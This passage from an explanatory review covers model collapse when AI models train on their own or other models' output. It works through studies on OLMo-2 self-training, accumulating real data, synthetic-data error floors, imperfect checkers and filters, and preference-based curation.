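OPT-125m may be too small and weak to represent modern models, so Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. OLMo-2's pretraining data is public, so they could measure perplexity on the text the models originally learned from.

In each round, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It wrote each text either without a prompt or starting from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a sample from the original corpus. After each round, the researchers tested the model on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

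| Model | Human text used as a prompt | Average score before | After one round | After three rounds | Perplexity before | Perplexity after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 12.01 |
| 13B | None | 65.3 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 10.07 |
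| 13B | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 10.12 |

After three rounds, every model had a slightly lower score and a slightly higher perplexity. Scores fell by at most 2.2 points, and perplexity rose by at most 9 percent. The 13-billion-parameter model lost more points than the smaller one.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity. They had the smaller model write three times as much text as needed, then kept the third that was most predictable to the model, the middle third or the least predictable third. After one round, the average score was 59.8 with the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least predictable third, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 before training. None of the filters improved on the score before training, but keeping the middle third avoided a drop. Perplexity on the original corpus rose in all three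 cases.

The paper's claim of degradation in all conditions is slightly too strong given the middle filter's score. Another apparent exception is the larger model's perplexity, which fell from 9.61 to 9.32 after one round without prompts. However, in the paper's control experiments, the perplexity of what seems to be the same model rose from 10.50 to 10.60, so the fall may reflect how the researchers measured it.

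A single round may also be too short to show what such filters do. When Le kept the most predictable half of OPT-125m's texts in each of ten generations, only 5 percent of rare words survived, compared with 57 percent when a random half was kept.

To check that the training procedure itself wasn't at fault, Nakamura and colleagues gave the models a billion tokens of real text from the corpus used in OLMo-2's next training stage. The smaller model's average rose from 59.9 to 60.6, while the larger model's stayed at 65.3. So for the larger model, the absence of a gain says little about self-generated text. The drop to 64.5 is more informative, because real text under the same settings caused no such drop. (The smaller model seemed to gain 6.4 points from another billion tokens of its original corpus. That is so much for more text of a familiar kind that it needs a second look.)

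These losses probably come less from drift than from the other two sources of error, in which the model fails to match its data, or from the way the texts were generated. With samples of a billion tokens, drift should barely affect average diversity in three rounds, yet the smaller model's texts became 10 to 20 percent less varied, by a measure of how much their meanings differ. Versions that lost more variety also didn't always lose more skill. The smaller model's texts were least varied after three rounds with 64-token prompts, but that version had the best score of the three.

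Quality seems to explain more. When GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted texts with real ones as potential training data, it chose the real text in 86 percent of cases after the first round and 98 percent after the third. But GPT-4o's choices are only a rough guide to what a model can learn from a text.

### Do improvements need outside information?

Many other studies report that models improve by training on their own output. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people made those improvements possible by supplying what they call external intelligence through carefully written prompts, well-chosen tasks and quality filters. On this view, a model learns from choices that people built into the pipeline rather than refining itself.

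Their data are compatible with this explanation but don't test it. They removed such help and saw no improvement, but they never put it back to see if improvement returned. The closest they came was varying the length of the human prompts. If outside information matters, longer prompts should help. With 64-token prompts, the smaller model got its best score but also its worst perplexity, and the larger model got the same score as with no prompt. Continuing a random piece of web text may be too weak a form of help.

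The biography experiment in the previous section fits the explanation better, because a model's own answers helped only after someone checked them against Wikipedia. But an experiment at Apple shows that checking isn't always necessary. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned the models on those solutions. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, but ran no tests and used no reference solutions. The share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on the first try rose from 42.4 to 55.3 percent, and all six models tested improved.

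The researchers attribute the improvement to a change in how the model chooses tokens. At some points in a program only one token is right, but the model still gives a little probability to many wrong ones. At other points several approaches would work. The researchers sampled the training solutions with settings that cut off the least likely tokens. Training on these samples removed many of the wrong options where only one token was right and kept most of the useful alternatives elsewhere. The improvement was larger when the model had five tries at each hard problem. Its success rate rose from 31.1 to 54.1 percent, so it had not settled on a single approach. Adjusting the sampling settings without training gave at most 43.5 percent on the first try.

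People chose the problems and sampling settings for this pipeline, and they compared settings by their scores on the same benchmark. If these choices counted as external intelligence, almost any experiment would support the explanation. A narrower version seems more defensible. Information about which answers are right must come from outside if the model doesn't already have it, but a model can get better at using what it has without any such information. Cutting off unlikely tokens discards rare content, but that can help a model write working programs. The Apple experiment ran for only one round, so it doesn't show whether the gains would last over many generations.

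### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues, who found the eight definitions of model collapse described in the first section, also argue that Shumailov and colleagues define early and late collapse but then present results that fit other definitions. The OPT-125m models did not collapse if collapse means ever-growing error, because their perplexity levelled off. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the result counts as collapse mainly because the later models wrote text that the original never would have.

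They find a similar problem in one of the theorems. Suppose we fit a bell curve to some numbers, draw new numbers from the curve, fit another curve to those and repeat. According to the theorem, the width of the curve shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the center of the curve wanders away, but a reader might assume that the shrinking causes it.

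The average is also misleading here because a few extreme runs account for its growth. In any one run, the center almost always settles, because its steps shrink along with the width. This supports the proposal in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) to define collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single sequence of models. Developers train one sequence and don't average over thousands. Similarly, the average frequency of the 1 percent item never changes, even though nearly every sequence eventually loses it.

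*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a much stricter standard, defining total collapse as convergence to a single token. None of the language models described here came close to that. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) notes that the field still has no general definition of collapse.

The OLMo-2 results count as collapse if any increase in error does, but they are far from catastrophic, and three rounds are too few to show whether the error would keep growing. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many collapse experiments discard all earlier data after each generation, which developers don't do. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error in practice, but they do expect models to lose rare content, at a rate nobody can yet predict. The OLMo-2 experiments don't help predict this rate because they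 measured average scores, average perplexity and overall variety, but not how well the models retained rare words or facts.

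## How much original data keeps the loop stable

Most of the loops in the previous section discarded each generation's training data before training the next model. Researchers have compared this approach, called replacement, with two others. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated. Under a fixed budget, all of that data is kept, but each model trains on a random sample of it, and the sample size stays constant.

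### Stories, molecules and faces

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "original" data was itself synthetic. Each model generated a new collection as large as TinyStories, which either replaced the previous training set or was added to it. The next model started from random weights, so it lacked the information from human text that Le found in pretrained weights.

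When newly generated text replaced the old data, loss on stories like the originals rose in every series. It rose faster when the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which favors the most probable tokens. By the eighth generation, a model with 125 million parameters was writing words like "possibilitant". When the new text was added to the old data instead, loss stayed level or fell. The larger training set explains only part of this difference. When the researchers discarded the old data but generated enough new text to match the size of the accumulated data, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

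Other kinds of data gave less uniform results. A model of molecular shapes got significantly worse in the first round of replacement but not much worse after that, and it held fairly steady under accumulation. Under replacement, an image generator trained on faces ended up producing nearly the same face every time. Under accumulation, which keeps the original data, its average error still rose, but much more slowly. Its faces still differed in major features such as gender, but they seemed to lose rarer details such as glasses and accessories.

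### Why the added error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, but estimating an average shows the same thing with less algebra. Suppose the first model estimates an average from one batch of real data, with an expected squared error of one unit. Each model then generates a batch of the same size, centered on its own estimate. The random scatter in that batch adds one unit of error to the batch's average.

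Under replacement, the next estimate is simply the average of the new batch, so every generation adds a full unit. Under accumulation, the old pool already averages out to the current estimate, and in generation k the new batch makes up only 1/k of the enlarged pool. Therefore

new estimate = old estimate + (noise in the new batch) / k

Squaring turns the factor 1/k into 1/k², which gives

error after n generations = 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.645

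The table compares this sum with the sums for replacement and for the control. In the control, generation k trains only on new synthetic data but gets k times as much of it, so it adds 1/k of a unit.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
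| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

In the regression version, one unit is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples per generation.

By generation 100, only 1 percent of the pool is real, yet the error is just 63 percent higher than the first model's. But it never falls below that starting level. The synthetic batches contain no new information about the true average, so a model that ignored them would do better. The falling loss in the story experiment must have another cause, perhaps that later models trained for more steps on their larger pools.

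Accumulation also protects rare words, at least if the learner is perfect. In the previous section's example, a word that occurred once had an 84 percent chance of disappearing within ten generations of replacement. Under accumulation, the original copy stays in the pool, and the models will probably write more. As long as none of them has done so, the batch from model k lacks the word with probability e^(−1/k). The chance that the first ten batches all lack it is

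e^−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) = 0.05

The face generator probably stopped producing faces with glasses because it couldn't represent such details well, and extra copies in the pool don't fix that error.

### A fixed training budget

Accumulation takes more compute with each generation, since generation 100 trains on 100 times as much data as generation 1. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested the fixed budget in five settings, ranging from fitting bell curves to pretraining on TinyStories and fine-tuning Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. In all five, the loss under the fixed budget was between those under the other two regimes. It rose slowly and usually levelled off, at a higher value than under accumulation.

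The averaging example gives the same order. Each model now sees only a sample of the pool, which adds up to one unit of error to its estimate. It also passes some of this error on to the pool through the batch it generates. For large batches, the total comes to

1 + 3 × (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

This is 1.75 in generation 2 and 2.65 in generation 10, and it never exceeds 2.94.

Kazdan and colleagues also asked whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training data. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on many mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones. The number and the share both mattered, but the number explained more of the variation in loss (59 percent, against 34 percent). With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, synthetic data almost always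 raised the loss, and removing all of it sometimes lowered the loss more than doubling the real data did.

### A small synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They proved that even a small share of synthetic data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. In their regression setting, the real labels follow one rule and the synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong one. The quality of the synthetic data is c², the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. If a share p of the data is synthetic, the trained model ends up a fraction p of the way from the right rule to the wrong one. When there are many more examples than inputs, its error is about

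σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the total number of examples. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose σ²d is 100 and c² is 1. With 10 percent synthetic data, the second term is 0.01, and the first term falls to the same level at 10,000 examples. With 1 percent, the second term is 0.0001, and the first reaches it only at a million examples.

The paper's example of a harmful share is 1 percent, while the review *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1 percent for the same result. The formula has no threshold, so both numbers are only illustrations. A smaller share lowers the floor, and a developer needs more data to notice that floor.

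Dohmatob and colleagues also show that giving synthetic examples less weight removes the error floor only if the weight goes to zero. Repeatedly regenerating the synthetic data from a model trained on the mixture restores normal progress, but in their tests with half real data, this worked less well than training on the real half alone.

Their experiments support the theory in part. Small networks that classified handwritten digits stopped improving when some of their labels were synthetic. Synthetic data slowed the progress of GPT-2 models trained on short stories. The researchers expect a plateau at larger scales but did not observe one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of degradation after one large-scale round of pretraining on text that a model had rephrased. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch led to notably higher loss, especially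 with small training sets. Rephrased text takes its content from an existing source, so its c² is probably lower.

### When accumulation fails

The case for accumulation also depends on how smoothly a model responds to its data. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulation keeps a broad class of models close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. Each generation's batch must reach a minimum size, which grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The class excludes models whose output can change completely after a tiny change in their parameters.

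Barzilai and Shamir also constructed a model outside this class that can collapse in the second generation, even though half of its training data is still real. The real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model matches them almost perfectly but gives a tiny probability to numbers between 2 and 3. In roughly one run in five, the batch it generates contains such a number. This kind of model can put a spike on a single point, and the spike gets much taller as its share of the probability grows. A tall spike on the stray number raises the likelihood of the whole dataset so much that the second model moves a large share of its probability there. Barzilai and Shamir call the example artificial and expect ordinary neural networks to satisfy their conditions at least approximately.

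*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic failure, in which fresh real data arrives in every round but nobody can tell it from the model's output. Suppose a classifier's first training set lacks a rare kind of example, and the classifier guesses the wrong label for it. Each later label for such an example is either a wrong one from the model, with probability α, or a right one from the real world. Ordinary training learns whichever label is more common. If α is above one half, there is a probability of 2α − 1 that the wrong labels take the lead at once and keep it forever, which is 20 percent when α is 0.6 and 80 percent when α is 0.9.

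Other training methods can still learn in this situation. One uses the fact that any label contradicting the previous model must have come from the real world. But it requires having access to the previous model and knowing what share of the data is synthetic. Developers who collect text from the web usually don't have either for every model that contributed to it.

Errors can also enter before the final model trains. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied prediction tasks in which a first step ranks thousands of variables and discards most of them. When models repeatedly relabeled a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 genes, the ranking drifted away from the genes that real labels would have selected, and predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels. Accumulation prevents this only if the pooled labels still rank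 the relevant variables above the others, because more data makes a ranking more precise but can't correct one that has reversed.

### How both sides can be right

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded as the number of generations grows, with a fixed number of examples per generation. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether the error keeps falling as the dataset grows, with the synthetic share and its quality held fixed. An error that settles at 1.645 units is bounded but stops falling, so it meets only the first criterion.

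The two papers also treat the source of the synthetic data differently. In the accumulation proof, the generators learn from the pool, so larger batches make them more accurate and c² shrinks. In the proof of strong collapse, c² stays the same however much data the developer collects. That assumption fits a developer who keeps collecting text from the same flawed model.

The error also depends on whether the generator was trained on different real data from ours. Suppose we estimate an average from one real batch and one synthetic batch. If the generator was trained on the same real batch, the error is 1.25 units, as in the table. If it was trained on another real batch of the same size, the error is 0.75 units, which is lower than using our real batch alone, because the synthetic data carries information from the batch we don't have.

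### Real data that thins out

Real data usually keeps arriving, although its share may fall. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied accumulation when each new batch mixes real and synthetic examples without labels. For bell curves in any number of dimensions, they proved that the estimates approach the truth exactly when the following sum grows without limit:

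sum over rounds of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole pool)

Each term in the sum is the fraction of the pool that is fresh real data. If all batches are the same size, the newest batch makes up about 1/t of the pool in round t. If real data stays at 1 percent of each batch, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the estimates eventually become exact. The same holds if the real share of each batch shrinks like 1/ln t. If it shrinks like 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

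As long as less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error in the estimated average falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. Above one half, the error falls much more slowly, and convergence can take a very long time.

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Pool growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 95% | about 1,000 times |
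| 99% | about 10^15 times |

Amin and colleagues had found the same turning point for averages of nearly any kind of data. The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that began with 20 real examples and added 10 per round, the error first rose by 25 percent when 90 percent of the added examples were synthetic. At synthetic shares of 90 to 95 percent, a pool of a million examples gave an estimate only as good as a thousandth of its real examples would have given alone. Reliable labels showing which examples are synthetic would therefore be very valuable in this range.

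Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Whenever new batches included real photographs, its images became better than those of the first generation, but they improved more slowly when the share of synthetic images was higher. At high shares, the improvement stopped after a while, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that this happened because their model and training method were simple.

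Other mathematical models do give a minimum share of human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats repeated training as a feedback process over a fixed set of categories. It shows that the AI models settle into a stable region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold.

### Models that train on one another

Text on the web comes from many models, and developers train models on the output of competitors' models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these relationships as a network with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. In every round, a model trains on fresh output from its sources and discards the old data. A source is stable if it never changes, like a natural data source or a model that no one retrains.

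Whether a model collapses depends on where its sources get their data. In one example, model 4 learns only from itself and collapses. Model 5 learns from model 4 and from a stable source, and it collapses too. Model 6 has no direct access to a stable source, but it learns from a model that does, and it avoids collapse. The floor formula above suggests why model 5 collapses despite its stable source. A fixed share p of its data comes from a model whose error c² keeps growing, so p²c² also keeps growing. A developer who adds a constant supply of human text may therefore still have a problem if another source no longer receives real data, either directly or through other models.

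### What a developer can infer about a safe share

The floor formula also shows why no single percentage is safe for everyone. Suppose a developer has a fixed set of real examples and can add any number of synthetic ones. Minimizing the error gives a best synthetic share of

(error with the real examples alone) / (2c²)

as long as this is below 1. Suppose the generator is as accurate as a model trained on 1,000 other real examples. A developer with 1,000 real examples then does best with a half-synthetic mixture, which lowers the error by 25 percent. For a developer with 10,000 real examples, the best share is 5 percent and lowers the error by only 2.5 percent, while a half-synthetic mixture would triple it. Kazdan and colleagues saw a similar reversal with Gemma, although this simple formula can't predict where it will occur in a language model.

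The evidence supports keeping the original data, recording which examples are synthetic, and being careful once most of the new data comes from models. But these results measure how well a model reproduces its original data. If that data consists of demonstrations by experts who knew more than they recorded, keeping more of it also preserves the model's false beliefs.

Developers can check whether synthetic data puts a floor under the model's error by training on real data alone and on the mixture, at several dataset sizes. If the mixture's advantage shrinks or reverses as the datasets grow, the synthetic data is probably starting to limit improvement. They need to make this comparison separately for rare content, because a bounded average error can hide a large loss there.

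## Filtering self-generated data with an imperfect checker

The results on data mixing apply to synthetic examples that enter the training set unfiltered. Developers usually discard some of these examples first, and the effect depends on what the filter selects for. It can select for correctness (right answers), coverage (examples that together span the range of the real data), or preference (examples that somebody likes). A filter can do well on one of these and badly on another.

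### How good the checker has to be

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies questions with two possible answers. The generator is wrong with probability p. The checker keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ.

Suppose the generator is right 60 percent of the time, and the checker keeps 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker keeps 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 54 of the 66 answers in the new training data, or 82 percent, are correct.

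According to their theorem, a simple classifier trained on unlimited data of this kind becomes perfectly accurate if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above this threshold. In the example the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9) = 0.75, well above the error rate of 0.4. The threshold is the error rate at which the checker keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Below it, right answers are in the majority, and a classifier too simple to memorize individual mistakes learns the majority pattern.

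Without a checker, φ and ψ are equal and the threshold is an error rate of 0.5, so with unlimited data a generator that is right 60 percent of the time doesn't need a filter. Generators with error rates between 0.5 and 0.75 need this filter for training to succeed. If a generator is right 30 percent of the time, the checker keeps 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones out of every 100 generated, which is enough. At 20 percent, it keeps 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and training fails.

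The threshold depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A checker that keeps 9 percent of right answers and 3 percent of wrong ones also produces data that is 82 percent correct, but the developer has to generate ten times as much data. But more data doesn't always help. In one simulation with an imperfect checker, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that this theory treats a generator's errors as random label noise. In the example, if the generator always gets the same 40 percent of questions wrong, the checker removes 70 percent of its answers to those questions, but all the remaining ones are wrong. The new model then learns the wrong answers to those questions, even though 82 percent of its data is correct.

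### Matrices and news summaries

Feng and colleagues first tested filtering on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, five numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space and that a computer can calculate accurately. A prediction counted as right if it was within 1 percent. After training on 200,000 examples, the model was right 20.2 percent of the time. It often produced a right answer without rating it the most probable. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4 percent of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was right in only 19.2 percent.

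The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the generator's predictions. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered predictions, 50 times the size of the generator's own training set, still did worse than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried filters that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model did better than the generator once the threshold in the formula reached about 0.65, which means discarding a little under half of the wrong answers.

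Filtering helped sooner than the theorem predicts. Feng and colleagues describe the threshold of 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, which would fit the theorem, but the generator is right 20.2 percent of the time, so its error rate is 0.80. At a threshold of 0.65, only about a third of the selected examples are right. Filtering probably still helped because a model can learn something from an eigenvalue that is off by 2 percent, but not from a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

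The second experiment used 307,000 news articles with summaries by professional writers. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on an eighth of them, had it summarize all the articles, and fine-tuned new models on selected summaries. They compared three ways of selecting:

- The first kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Training on the best eighth beat training on all 307,000 human summaries.
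- The second kept the summaries that a fine-tuned Llama-3 found most predictable. This did about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator.
- The third kept the summaries that the generator itself found most predictable. The resulting model beat the generator. (A later section covers models that judge their own work.)

A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better checker. The threshold formula, adapted to partial matches, correctly ranked the three methods before any training, so developers can use it to compare checkers on a sample with known answers.

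The first result shows that a model's output contains very good training data, but finding that data took as much human writing as the full dataset, because the filter needed a human summary of every article. The filter also selected for word overlap with human summaries, which was the same measure used as the test score.

### What repetition does to the errors that pass

Which wrong answers get through matters little in a single round but a great deal over many rounds. In the example, we now assume that each new model gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as its training data. In one case, every wrong answer has the same 30 percent chance of passing. In the other, 30 percent of the first model's wrong answers are plausible mistakes that always pass, and the rest never pass.

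| Rounds | Correct, if errors pass at random | Correct, if the same errors always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 93% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 78% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 75% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 59% |

The two checkers look identical after one round. With the first checker, the odds of a right answer triple every round. The second checker removes all the obvious mistakes in the first round, but after that it favors plausible mistakes over right answers, because it passes all the plausible mistakes and only 90 percent of the right answers. By the twelfth round, the model trained with it is worse than it was at the start.

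Yi and colleagues found the same sequence of early gains and later losses in linear regression. Their checker has its own estimate of the quantity the model is trying to learn and accepts examples that lie close enough to that estimate. The checker's bias is the distance between its estimate and the true value.

Suppose, for example, that a model is estimating an average whose true value is 10, and the checker's estimate is 10.5. Each round of generating, filtering and retraining halves the gap between the model's estimate and the checker's. The table shows how far the model's estimate is from the true value for three starting points.

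| Rounds | Model starts at 12 | Model starts at 9 | Model starts at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first model improves throughout, the second improves and then gets worse, and the third gets worse from the start. All three end at the checker's estimate. Yi and colleagues proved that this happens in their setting if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The checker's bias alone determines where the model settles, and its strictness affects only how fast the model gets there.

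The pull toward the checker also keeps random errors from accumulating indefinitely. Under unfiltered replacement, each generation added one unit of error to the estimate. If filtering halves the gap every round and the batches stay the same size, Yi and colleagues' bound limits the accumulated random error to two thirds of a unit, however many rounds follow.

In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a checker rated most realistic. They scored it by FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. The best retrained model reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded severely. But the checker had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so it passed on information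 the generator lacked. Checkers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weakest ones made the generator worse.

### Why a stricter checker isn't always better

In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study an unbiased checker, which accepts an answer if it is within δ of the exact correct value. Each generated answer is the correct value plus the model's error and random noise of size σ, where σ plays the role of the sampling temperature in a language model.

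The noise turns out to be useful. If σ is much larger than δ, the checker accepts mainly answers in which the noise happened to cancel the model's error, and training on them removes most of that error. For a small enough δ/σ, each round multiplies the squared initial error by at most

(2/9) × (δ/σ)⁴

At δ/σ = 0.1, this would be a factor of about 1/45,000. The remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks as the model generates more examples. If δ is much larger than σ, nearly all of a fairly accurate model's answers pass the checker, errors included. The number of rounds needed to remove a given share of the error then grows at least as fast as the square of δ/σ.

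So an unbiased checker leads the model to the truth, apart from sampling error. The threshold again affects how fast the model gets there, and a tighter threshold also reduces the sampling error if the developer retrains the whole model.

Developers often retrain only some of a model's parameters, and in that case a tighter threshold can increase error. The frozen parameters keep their errors, and the retrained ones partly adjust to those errors. As the checker gets stricter, fewer examples remain to average out the effect of the frozen parameters' errors. In one regime, error falls and then rises as the threshold δ decreases. The best threshold is roughly the size of the frozen parameters' error.

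Sheen and Zhou saw a similar curve when they trained a model to rate how similar two sentences are. The model made 32,000 predictions, and the checker compared them with human ratings. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest test error, whether they retrained all the parameters or half of them. When they held the number of accepted examples constant, a strict threshold worked best. Much of the harm from strict thresholds therefore seems to come from having too little data. The human ratings also contain errors, so matching them very closely is less useful.

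A strict checker also changes which questions remain in the data. If a model's answers hardly vary, the checker can't find a better answer to a question the model gets wrong, so it mostly keeps questions the model already answers well. Suppose half of a set of problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. A checker that never makes a mistake then produces a training set with only 10 percent hard problems. This filter is perfect for correctness and poor for coverage. (In the prize puzzle, similarly, keeping only true successes preserved the model's overconfidence.)

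### A checker built from narrow data

Filtered data loses more coverage when the checker's own examples come from a narrow part of the real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals and banks that can't share their records. Each institution filters synthetic data by comparing it with its own cases, which removes valid examples of kinds it has rarely seen.

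They proved that this can stop accumulation, the previous section's remedy, from preventing collapse. Suppose the data follow a bell curve, possibly in many dimensions, and the filter always keeps the fraction of new examples closest to a fixed target. The average of the accumulated pool then moves to the target, and the variance shrinks to zero. Without selection, the expected variance levels off close to its original value (about 98 percent of it for batches of 100).

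The reason is the newest batch's share of the pool, which is about 1/t in round t. If selection makes the batch's variance smaller than the pool's by a constant proportion ψ (a different quantity from the ψ above), the pool's variance changes by a factor of about 1 − ψ/t. These factors multiply over many rounds, so the variance falls like t^(−ψ). If ψ is 0.5, the variance drops to a tenth by the time the pool is 100 times as large. The original data stays in the pool, but its share keeps shrinking, and each new batch is narrower than the last.

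In the experiments, Qiao and colleagues divided real images unevenly among ten parties. An image generator produced four times as many images as needed in each round, and a filter chose a quarter of them. These are the FID scores after ten rounds, where lower is again better:

| Images kept | CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | STL-10 (objects and animals) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 106 | 95 | 96 |
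| Closest to the average of the local reference | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Best match to the variation in the local reference | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Closest to the centers of clusters of generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to a reference pooled from all parties | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Chosen by combining scores from all parties | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On the two varied datasets, both filters with a local reference did worse than random choice. They did better than random choice on faces, probably because faces share a structure that even a skewed sample captures. When the parties had evenly mixed images, selection reduced the damage. In a more extreme test with only airplanes as the reference, variety fell quickly.

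In the last two methods, the parties build a joint reference by exchanging artificial data points that lie between their datasets, rather than their raw images. This doesn't formally guarantee privacy, and the result still depends on whether the parties' combined data covers the full range.

### Curators who pick their favorites

A preference filter doesn't need a right answer. Some image generators show four pictures for each request, and the user picks one. The dataset JourneyDB, for example, contains pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when such picks become training data. A user who sees K pictures picks x with probability

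e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K pictures)

where r(x) measures how much people like the picture.

Suppose a model draws in two styles equally often, and 60 percent of users choose style A when they see both. The model shows two pictures at a time and then trains on the picks. If a is the current share of style A, the next share is

a² + 2a(1 − a) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both pictures are in style A, and the second covers mixed pairs. Style A's share rises from 50 to 55 percent after one round, 74 percent after five and 89 percent after ten. By then, a mild majority preference has reduced the style that 40 percent of users prefer to 11 percent of the pictures.

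Ferbach and colleagues proved that when a model is retrained on its own curated pictures without real data, average reward (measured as e^r) rises to the highest level the first model could produce, and differences in reward disappear. Pictures tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other. If users choose from a very large number of pictures, t rounds of curation and retraining have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, so each additional round is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

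In experiments with CIFAR-10, a model retrained with a reward for airplanes produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. A less direct reward, an image classifier's confidence in whatever class it recognized, also made the mix of classes more and more uneven. This reward didn't target any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A filter meant for quality can therefore reduce coverage.

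Real data limits how rare any kind of picture can become. If a third of each training set is curated pictures and the rest is real, and the model learns its data exactly, every kind of picture keeps at least two thirds of its real frequency. With this mixture, the class shares stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

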